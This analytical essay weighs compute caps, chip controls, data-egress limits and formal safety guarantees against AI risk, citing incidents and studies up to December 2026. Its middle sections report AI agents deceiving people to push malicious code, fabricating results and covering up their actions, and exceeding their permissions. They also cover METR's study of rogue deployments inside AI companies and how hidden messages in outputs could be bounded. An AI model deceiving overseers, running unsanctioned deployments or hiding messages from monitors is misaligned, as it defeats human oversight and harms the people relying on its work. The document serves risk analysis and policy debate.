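Smuggling shows how far duties that exist only on paper can fall short. thezvi, in *AI #167*, put the Nvidia chips smuggled into China at about 3% of the world's computing power in May 2026. Three percent of every million chips is 30,000, enough for the example run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). An expiring licence would have made those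 chips far less useful to their buyers, but no law can add one to a chip already beyond its reach.

### When a cap is more than a delay

How long a cap on training stays effective depends on how many chips lie outside it and how quickly the computing needed for a dangerous ability falls. Suppose that training a model with that ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that a group outside the cap is willing to train for a year. The table shows how long the group would have to wait before its chips could finish the training in that time.

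| Example chips outside the cap | Wait if the need falls 3-fold a year | Wait if it falls 44-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 years | 14 months |
| 1,000 | 23 months | 7 months |
| 8,000 | none | none |

A cap reliably limits an ability only if the chips outside it always have less computing power than the ability requires. The cap therefore has to cover old chips, smuggled chips and every important maker, and breaking the controls on one chip must not make it easy to break them on thousands more. It has to count all the training that adds to a model's abilities, at every site. As efficiency gains reduce the computing the ability needs, the threshold has to fall just as fast while leaving room for legitimate work. This can last indefinitely only if the gains run out while the ability still takes more computing than ordinary users need, and nobody knows whether that will happen.

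A cap is more likely to work against dangers that come from running many copies of a model. Better training methods don't shrink a model that someone has already stolen, so running a thousand copies of it still takes thousands of chips. Newer chips with more memory reduce that number, so the regulator would have to adjust the limit, but it can find a chip's memory in the specification.

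## The risks that remain when the limits hold

If all three kinds of limit work, model weights stay in the data centre, agents can use only the computers their developer gives them, and every AI chip enforces its cap. But customers still receive the model's answers, and the developer's staff still act on what it writes. Much of the remaining danger comes from what these people do in response to the model's output.

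### Answers that help the wrong person

A group using ChatGPT built a full-chain exploit of Chrome in six days, according to thezvi in *AI #190*. Such an exploit combines several flaws, typically so that an attacker can take over a computer when its user visits a web page. The group claimed a $250,000 bounty, but criminals could ask for the same help, and a cap on outbound data would not stop them. Even if the project took 10 million tokens of answers, the uncompressed text would be about 45 MB, or 0.05% of a 100 GB daily cap.

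Developers deal with this danger through refusals and filters, which depend on judging what a request means and so can't be as certain as a byte count. A meter on the outbound cable, for example, would not have detected the 11-month lapse in Anthropic's biology filters.

A developer can also restrict a dangerous model to a few approved users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and members of a private online forum gained access to it the same day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This incident is probably the two-week breach described earlier. The group kept using the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking.

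The forum members didn't need to steal the weights because the model was already answering them. But an intruder who only has access to a model can do less with it than someone who steals its weights. The intruder can't retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can inspect the requests if it keeps logs. Once the developer closes the account, the intruder keeps only the answers already collected.

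### Agents that deceive people

In July 2026, AI agents in a test at AISI, the British government institute, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

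In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a project maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outbound data on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been acting this way since 25 July.

The agents did not need to escape to do any of this. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. A short allowlist of sites would have blocked some of the 19 actions. But if the list had included GitHub, which hosts the project, the agent could still have posted its code and false messages there.

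AISI doesn't know how often agents would do this in other conditions, or whether these agents believed the people were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. In other runs, the agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and some misbehaved anyway.

An agent inside an AI company could deceive the staff who review and deploy its work. Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does the whole research process, people will depend on AI-written explanations to understand it. An agent that altered a few lines of a safety test would not need to get the change past a boundary, because the staff would install it themselves.

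The evidence so far is mostly of lesser dishonesty. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the main developers acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents fabricated results or tried to cover up what they had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about deliberate plots, but a fabricated safety result can do harm whatever the agent's motive.

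### Unauthorised running inside AI companies

An AI may be able to run without supervision inside the company that built it, where its weights and licensed chips are already in place. METR studied this possibility in a pilot assessment of "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it going.

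METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

One copy of the 3-trillion-weight model needs 24 H100 chips. A company with 500,000 of them could lose track of 24, which is about 0.005% of its stock. A thousand copies would need 24,000 chips, or nearly 5%, and somebody would probably notice that their computing jobs had slowed down.

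METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently from the pilot before approving the release of its information, and that companies could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the published report.

Events since then fit METR's expectation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a highly capable research model that only OpenAI's staff could use, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But the agents used OpenAI's computers for purposes nobody there had approved, and a limit on the total number of chips would not have prevented this.

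### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report named seven developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), that report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of almost 3 million a day.

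Those numbers are small compared with ordinary traffic. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba's exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens and take up about 53 GB at 1.4 bits per token. That much text is a large training set, whereas 53 GB of stolen, uncompressed weights would be less than 3% of a 2 TB model and useless alone.

A cap on training would not stop the next step either. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the 10²⁶ threshold. A thousand of the example chips could do it in under four days. The count would also have to include the model's original training, but the total could still be well below the threshold.

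Anthropic argues that chip restrictions still help, because distillation on this scale takes advanced chips. That is a reasonable argument for limiting how many chips a developer can get, but it gives much less support to a cap that allows any run below 10²⁶.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs*, a Straits Times article carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller model. The risk of catastrophe depends a good deal on which skills are preserved, and Anthropic says copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

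The developers and the two governments disagree about how much of this is wrongdoing. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes malicious copying as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and American developers routinely use it on their own models.

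Developers can ban suspicious accounts, but Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is much harder to stop companies from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. The buyer doesn't need an account, and each conversation might be legitimate when it takes place.

### Ideas small enough to say aloud

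A better method for training models can be smaller still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for their RAND study and found no strong link between how valuable such an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which someone could have given away in an overheard phone call. A daily cap of 100 GB allows about 33 million pages of text, and this idea would take up only a few.

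One well-informed employee can be enough. The experts thought that even amateurs with a budget of $1,000 could use some methods, such as tricking staff or exploiting former employees. The danger from insiders is real, since thezvi reports that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug.

RAND's main remedy is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. Against the most capable states, RAND would go as far as travel restrictions and on-site housing. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict division would slow their work. The experts disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slowdown.

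Stolen ideas stay useful longer than stolen model weights, because the thief can apply them to every later model. But the thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. Limits on computing power therefore reduce the danger from this kind of theft, though not from harmful answers or deception. They protect less if the stolen idea reduces the computing power needed for training, because developing an ability that once required a run over the cap may then be possible under it.

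### Where the effort goes next

Criminologists call it displacement when crime that police block in one place moves elsewhere. The distillation campaigns appear to include several examples. In one, according to Infobae, the Chinese developer Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. It found the defences harder to breach, gave up, and moved to the older Opus 4.6.

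Effort blocked at one company can also move to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data copiers obtained from its models by 90–99%. Anonymous sources said that two of the developers accused of copying then turned to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. If it is true, total copying may have fallen by far less than Anthropic's figure, which covers only its own models.

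Limits on chips may have a similar effect. The Reuters review describes Chinese developers using answers from American models partly to make up for the chips they can't buy. Anthropic also expects thieves to take more interest in its models' weights as it closes easier routes.

A limit rarely loses all its benefit when people switch to another route. Zhipu ended up copying an older model, and a thief who can't send weights over a network has to risk stealing them in person. Some people will give up. But a company that measures only the route it blocked will overestimate how much the limit reduced the risk.

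### One cause, several failures

Developers often place several limits on one route, hoping an attacker won't get through all of them. If three limits each have a 5% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If there is also a 2% chance of an event that disables all three at once, the chance of total failure rises to about one in 50, and adding a fourth limit with the same weakness would barely change it.

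An insider with enough authority could defeat several limits at once, because the same person might be able to raise the outbound cap, approve a larger computing quota and carry a storage device out of the building. Anthropic's Mythos breach shows that suppliers can create a similar risk. Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the forum group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group located the model using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI. The group would still have got in even if Anthropic's own network had been fully secure.

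Political decisions are harder to engineer around, and they could defeat the limits even if the hardware works exactly as designed. A government could license a project of its own that the chips would otherwise stop, or voters could elect leaders who want to remove the limits. Voluntary limits are even weaker. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

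### How much risk is left

A simple formula puts these effects together. The fraction of the original risk that remains is

(1 − w) + w[q + (1 − q)d]

- **w** is the share of the risk that comes through the limited routes.
- **q** is the chance that the limits fail.
- **d** is the share of the blocked risk that moves to other routes.

The limits do not reduce the share of risk they don't cover, 1 − w. Of the share they cover, w, a fraction q remains because the limits fail. When they hold, a fraction d of the risk they block returns by another route.

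If w = 0.5, q = 0.05 and d = 0.3, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.6675, so about 67% of the risk remains. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table changes one value at a time.

| Values | Risk remaining |
|---|---|
| w = 0.5, q = 0.05, d = 0.3 | 67% |
| w = 0.2 | 87% |
| w = 0.8 | 47% |
| q = 0 | 65% |
| q = 0.2 | 72% |
| d = 0 | 53% |
| d = 0.6 | 81% |

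The limits remove a share of risk equal to w(1 − q)(1 − d), or about 33% with the starting values. Making the limits perfectly reliable would raise that share by less than two percentage points, while ending displacement would raise it by 14. So once a limit is fairly reliable, it may be better to spend additional money on the other routes attackers are likely to try.

That advice depends on q being small. OpenAI's controls for keeping its models off the internet failed in July, so 5% could be too low for limits that consist mainly of software. q should also include the chance that a single cause makes several limits fail together, which can make it much larger than an estimate based on testing each limit separately.

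People will disagree most about w. Moon and Varshney, who think the gravest failures of AI agents all involve crossing a boundary, would presumably choose a high value, while someone who worries mainly about persuasion, or about open-weight models that are already public, would choose a low one. The formula also assumes that displaced risk keeps its full size. If attackers end up with an older model or a partial copy, d should be lower than the share who try again.

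### Whether people can correct the rest

A figure like 67% can be read to mean that most of the risk remains. On this view, outbound caps and chip limits are worth having, but they leave the hard problem mostly unsolved, and the routes they don't cover become more dangerous as AI improves. Kokotajlo told the senators that companies with automated research could have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

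The limits may instead be worth more than the share of risk they block suggests. Nobody can recall stolen weights or be sure of finding every copy of a replicating AI, but people can notice and correct many other harms. AISI stopped its agents, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, and METR thought companies could shut down a rogue deployment if they made it a priority. If these cases are typical, it makes sense to block the routes to irreversible harm first and deal with other harms as they appear.

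The formula can include this. Suppose people manage to correct a share c of the harm on the unlimited routes, including harm that moves there from elsewhere, but none of the harm on the limited ones. Without limits, the uncorrected harm is

w + (1 − w)(1 − c)

With limits, it is

wq + [(1 − w) + w(1 − q)d](1 − c)

The second divided by the first is the fraction of lasting harm that remains. In the table, w, q and d stay at their starting values.

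| Share of other harm that people correct (c) | Lasting harm remaining |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 16% |

At c = 90%, the same limits that looked disappointing remove more than four-fifths of the lasting harm. Much of the dispute between the two readings is therefore about how well people can notice and repair what the limits let through.

The evidence on that is mixed, partly because the remaining routes differ. A developer can cut off an intruder who is using a model on the developer's own systems, and can probably close down a small rogue deployment once it finds one. Copied abilities and leaked research ideas are as hard to take back as stolen weights. Anthropic often bans accounts within two hours of the start of a distillation campaign, according to IBTimes UK, but the copier keeps whatever it has already collected. Some of the routes that the limits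 cover are reversible, since inspectors can stop a forbidden training run halfway. The second table is somewhat too favourable to the limits because some remaining routes are hard to reverse and some limited ones are not.

Correction also depends on somebody noticing. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the same Senate hearing that agents now do so much work so fast that people often can't supervise it in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If those monitors miss more as the agents improve, c will fall, and more of the remaining harm will be permanent.

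## How advocates of quantitative safety guarantees answer

Caps on data, chips and connections restrict what an AI system can use or send, but they don't quantify the harm it might do. Some researchers want to prove a limit on the harm itself, for example that an AI controlling part of a power grid has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout this year. They call this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. Advocates treat a simple cap as the easiest case of the same method, so they and their critics disagree partly about how far anyone can extend such caps.

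### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues build every guarantee from three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces evidence, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Suppose an AI decides how fast to charge a large battery. The specification is that the battery never gets hotter than 50 °C, and in the world model, charging at full power heats it by at most 2 °C a minute. The verifier can use both to check a plan without anyone having to understand how the AI chose it. If the battery is at 44 °C and the AI proposes two minutes at full power, the verifier can prove that the temperature will not pass 48 °C, so the plan goes ahead. Four minutes could take it to 52 °C, so the verifier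 rejects that plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the strength of world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. The table gives some of the grades.

| | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | 2: a standard set of tests |
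| Middle | 3: a probabilistic model that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| High | 4: a model with a proof that it fits the laws of physics | 6: hand-written rules for safety in general | 9: a proven ceiling on the chance of failure |
| Highest | 5: none needed, because the proof covers every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: the same ceiling, with a proof short enough for people to read |

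The grades reflect how much safety a method would provide if it worked, not how likely it is to work. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can search for failures for a limited time and then report how much remains unchecked.

### What a bound looks like

A finished guarantee has the form

P(H | M) ≤ p

If the world model M is correct, the probability that the system causes harm of type H within a stated period is at most p.

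The number p does not cover mistakes in M. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for them. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A system that never breaks its specification in the model will then keep to it in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the battery's world model makes one prediction a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee weakens quickly:

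| Period | Steps | Chance of staying safe is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 92% |
| 1 week | 604,800 | 55% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7% |

These are minimums, since a wrong prediction about a battery usually does no harm. But to promise 99% for a whole year, the engineers would need an ε of about one in 3 billion, and it is hard to see how they could establish that.

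One proposal is to approve the AI for a short period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Short periods make the proof easier, but they don't reduce the total risk from an inaccurate world model, because 720 hourly approvals cover as much time as one 30-day approval. Renewals reduce that risk only if someone uses them to compare the world model with what happened and correct it.

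### A cap as the simplest case

A cap on outbound data fits this form. H is the event that more than 100 GB leaves the building in a day. M has two assumptions: all data leaves through one cable, and the cable carries at most 9.25 megabits per second. The verifier only has to calculate that the cable can carry at most about 99.9 GB a day (9.25 million bits per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte). Under M, the probability p of H is therefore zero.

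By the grades above, this is a level 10 proof of a level 3 specification. The only remaining doubt is whether M is accurate, which it isn't if there is a second cable or an employee with a storage device. Engineers can check M because it doesn't include people or meanings.

A cap on training is equally simple to specify. H might be "more than 10²⁶ operations go into one model". For a single group of chips, M has to include the claims that the counters work and that nobody has opened the enclosures. For the whole world, M also has to include the claim that nobody has enough chips without counters to exceed the cap. This makes the world model very hard to verify, because it now covers smugglers, factories and governments.

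Dalrymple and colleagues include both kinds of limit in their programme. One of their worked examples is a data centre that must obey legal caps on computing. They also list AI hardware with a fixed location, a limited lifetime or a remote off-switch among the "low-hanging fruit" that needs no complicated specification.

### The gatekeeper plan and what became of it

ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the flexHEG reports, has put £59 million into a programme to develop such guarantees, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only within proven limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out three jobs for advanced AI models in building one:

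1. Help experts write a world model and a specification that people can audit.
2. Search for proofs that limit the probability of unsafe behaviour.
3. Train a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify.

An ordinary safety test estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions. Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on unsafe outcomes that would hold for an infinite set of starting conditions. The programme would demonstrate such a limit in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where full use could be worth billions of pounds.

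ARIA planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine-learning work, with applications due by 1 October 2025, according to its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. ARIA cancelled the grant that autumn. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. For the same reason, Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

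ARIA then dropped the next phase of its work on physical systems. The programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false. Openly available high-risk AI is a serious problem for a gatekeeper, which protects only against AI that people agree to run behind it. Open-weight models weaken an outbound cap for much the same reason.

Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published that May, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million went into open-source tools that let many AI agents write mathematical models and proofs, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. Eight projects now have funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

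*Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, describes eight-week cycles for the cybersecurity teams. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The call was still open to new teams in December 2026, and the programme ends a year later.

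ARIA has moved its programme from physical systems, where critics doubted that proofs would work, to software, where most critics already agreed that they do. It gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, not any failure of proofs, so the change does not refute the original idea. But the more ambitious claim, that proofs can work for physical systems, remains largely untested.

### Modelling a complicated world

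Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, whereas the worst AI dangers involve people, bodies and societies that nobody can model precisely. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it covered bugs in the code, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

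Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would take a simulation of an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, says such a proof would need something comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

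Advocates reply that a model can be useful without being precise. They want a conservative over-approximation, a model that allows for everything that could really happen and probably for some things that couldn't. In the battery example, four minutes of charging on a cold day might take the battery only to 47 °C, but the verifier still rejects the plan because it can't rule out 52 °C. The model's inaccuracy makes charging slower but no less safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists this kind of modelling among the goals of the programme's theory teams.

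A machine that makes DNA to order could refuse every sequence that is not on a list approved by a biosafety board. It would not need a model of the human body, because the board would have assessed the approved sequences in advance. A commenter on Dickson's essay accuses it of attacking a straw man, because the proposal was for a machine that can't make certain pathogens, not one that can predict the effects of any sequence. However, a machine limited to the approved list would also refuse harmless and useful sequences that the board had not yet considered.

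This answers Dickson where refusing to act loses little, but it is much less convincing where a conservative model would rule out most useful work. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 6 metres per second each second. It needs about 13 metres and 2.2 seconds to stop. If the model includes the possibility that a child could run in any direction at 4 metres per second, the car has to slow down whenever a child is within about 9 metres of the road ahead. The guarantee would be sound, but the car would have to drive very slowly on a busy street.

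### Harms outside the specification

Even a perfect proof of a narrow property can leave out the harms people fear most. Dickson's example is misinformation. A chatbot's developer can't know where a reply will end up or whom it will influence, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

Advocates mostly concede this. They do not propose to prove that a chatbot is safe, because ordinary language is too open-ended. They would rather apply the method to power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well, and hope that many narrow applications would add up to broad protection. Critics find this evasive. They say advocates use closed, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees matter.

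Some advocates describe guaranteed safe AI as a way to use systems so good at manipulating people that no one could safely talk to them. Critics have fairly asked how anyone could write the conservative model of human psychology this would require, and no advocate has produced one.

A verifier can limit the messages an AI hides in its work by proving that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, and this choice carries one bit. If 1,000 plans would be acceptable, choosing one or declining carries log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits, so 1,000 such answers could hide a little over a kilobyte. Eliminating the leak would probably take too much computation, but keeping it far below the size of a model's weights looks feasible. The method does not prevent answers that meet the specification but still mislead their reader.

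### Specifications that leave things out

Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the world. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable AI may satisfy it in ways that defeat its purpose. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

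Advocates reply that engineers can specify much less by listing only the states that a system must never enter. Adding a simple, trusted backup controller makes verification even easier, because the verifier then only has to check that the backup could still keep the system out of those states after the AI's next action.

Suppose the battery's temperature can rise by at most one more degree after the backup disconnects the charger. The AI may charge for another minute if the battery is at 47 °C, because 47 + 2 + 1 = 50. At 48 °C the total would be 51, so the backup takes over. The verifier doesn't have to examine the AI's longer plans.

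This is a good reply for machines that can return to a safe state, but the hardest cases in AI safety often have no such state. A backup controller can't retrieve stolen weights or undo the effect of a lie on someone who has already acted on it. For those harms, the specification has to rule out the first mistake, and the objection still mostly holds except where a simple substitute, such as a count of bytes, is good enough.

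Someone also has to choose p, the acceptable level of risk. Even with a proof that the chance of a blackout is below 1%, a government would still have to decide whether 1% is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues think this level should ideally come from public deliberation, and ARIA has funded social scientists to study how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on one.

### From the model to the machine

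Suppose a DNA machine comes with a flawless proof. Dickson asks how the buyer would know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with no altered circuits or hidden backdoors. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

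Advocates answer with cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system, and with tamper-resistant hardware such as flexHEG. These help, but they rely on further assumptions about factories and enclosures, and flexHEG's designers expect early versions to need physical inspections too. Advocates thus largely accept Dickson's conclusion on this point, but the two sides still disagree about whether companies and governments would tolerate the inspectors.

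The other answer is to monitor the system while it runs. If the battery heats by 3 °C in a minute, the world model is wrong, and the backup can take over before the temperature reaches 50 °C. The proof limits how often the system fails when the model is right, and the monitor limits the damage when the model is wrong. Some critics say that a real guarantee would make such monitoring pointless, but this confuses the two risks. Still, the need for a monitor does show that the word "guarantee" overstates what the proof provides. One suggestion from the debate is to call the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measure progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions.

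ARIA acknowledges in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones, and that the trusted base may fail in use. The programme therefore pays a team to attack software that already has a proof.

### Where AI helps, and where it may not

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and specifications until it is far more capable than human experts, which would be too late. His prediction about proofs has held up well. ARIA's call cites a test in which ordinary language models had to write verified programs from 12,504 ready-made specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Anthropic has since gone well beyond those exercises with its proofs for 123 software libraries.

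All these cases involved modelling computers, which follow rules that engineers wrote. There is much less evidence that AI can produce trustworthy models of hospitals, economies or ecosystems. One team in ARIA's programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built a library of models of its supply chains. This work is useful, but the interviews suggest that much of the relevant knowledge still has to come from people.

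Secure software is therefore the most plausible early gain. In an earlier project by DARPA, the American military's research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Advocates could answer that a rogue AI is less dangerous when software has fewer flaws for it to exploit. Both can be right, since more secure software reduces the damage an AI can do but doesn't change what the AI tries to do.

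### Keeping hard problems out of solvable ones

Some defenders of narrow guarantees instead reply that critics keep attaching unsolvable problems to solvable ones. A proof that code has no memory errors won't stop a con artist from talking an employee out of a password, but that is no reason to leave such errors in, or to put off removing them until someone can prove that employees can't be tricked.

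Their main example is a self-driving car. Engineers would start with a verified operating system and add sensors with known failure rates. Simple, verified code would then block any action by the driving AI that broke a published set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The aim is for the car never to cause an accident, although it cannot prevent other drivers from hitting it.

The example also shows how easily such claims are overstated. An early version said that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After critics pointed to pedestrians, slippery roads and obstacles, the defenders changed "have" to "cause" and added a list of exceptions. They maintain that the published rules do cover pedestrians who behave reasonably. Critics reply that real pedestrians often don't, and that the whole difficulty lies in applying the rules on real roads.

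The argument works against anyone who dismisses a guarantee just for being narrow. A cap on outbound data can't stop persuasion, but that doesn't make it any worse at stopping theft. The argument doesn't show that narrow guarantees will ever add up to a broad one, so a defender who uses it has to claim only what the proof covers. It also ignores displacement, the possibility that blocking one route to harm shifts attempts to another.

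### Enough, a stopgap or one layer

People who favour coarse limits disagree about what the limits are for. The boldest view is that they are enough to stop some threats. The SL5 Task Force comes close to this view on the theft of weights over a network, because it wants a cap low enough to work even if nobody detects the thief. In its call, ARIA takes a similar view of attacks that consist purely of sending data to a computer, because an attacker would find no flaws to exploit in software proven to behave only as intended.

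The objections about psychology and human values have little force against this view, because it makes no claim about either. Its weakness is that it addresses only part of the threat. ARIA's call estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so stopping all of them would still leave 60–70% of that cost. The call excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, which need other defences.

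A second view is that coarse limits are a stopgap until richer guarantees exist. Some advocates expect AI-assisted attacks to force people to install crude protections quickly, before better ones are ready. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author of the 2024 proposal, calls for a stricter rule in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Tegmark would make it illegal to release artificial general intelligence until developers can provide quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

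Waiting for guaranteed systems is attractive only if the research is eventually finished. In 2024, Dalrymple estimated that rival powers could rationally agree to confine superhuman AI to guaranteed systems if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Dalrymple said the common perception at the time was 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%. Ammann's view that agreement has become less likely weakens this case considerably. The time gained from a cap is less valuable if nobody is on course to finish the richer guarantee before that time runs out.

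The third view, that coarse limits are one layer among several, is the easiest to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues hold it. They want research on low-effort tests and ambitious proofs to proceed together, so that the best available protection is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives, and they expect location limits and off-switches to be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail. Almost every objection is compatible with this view, partly because its supporters claim so little. They still have to say how much risk each layer removes, which nobody has measured.

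The layers also depend on one another. The programme relies on leading AI systems to write models, specifications and proofs, so Ammann lists as an open question whether those systems will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker will catch an unreliable AI's bad proofs, but it won't catch a specification that leaves out something important, as happened with PocketFlow.
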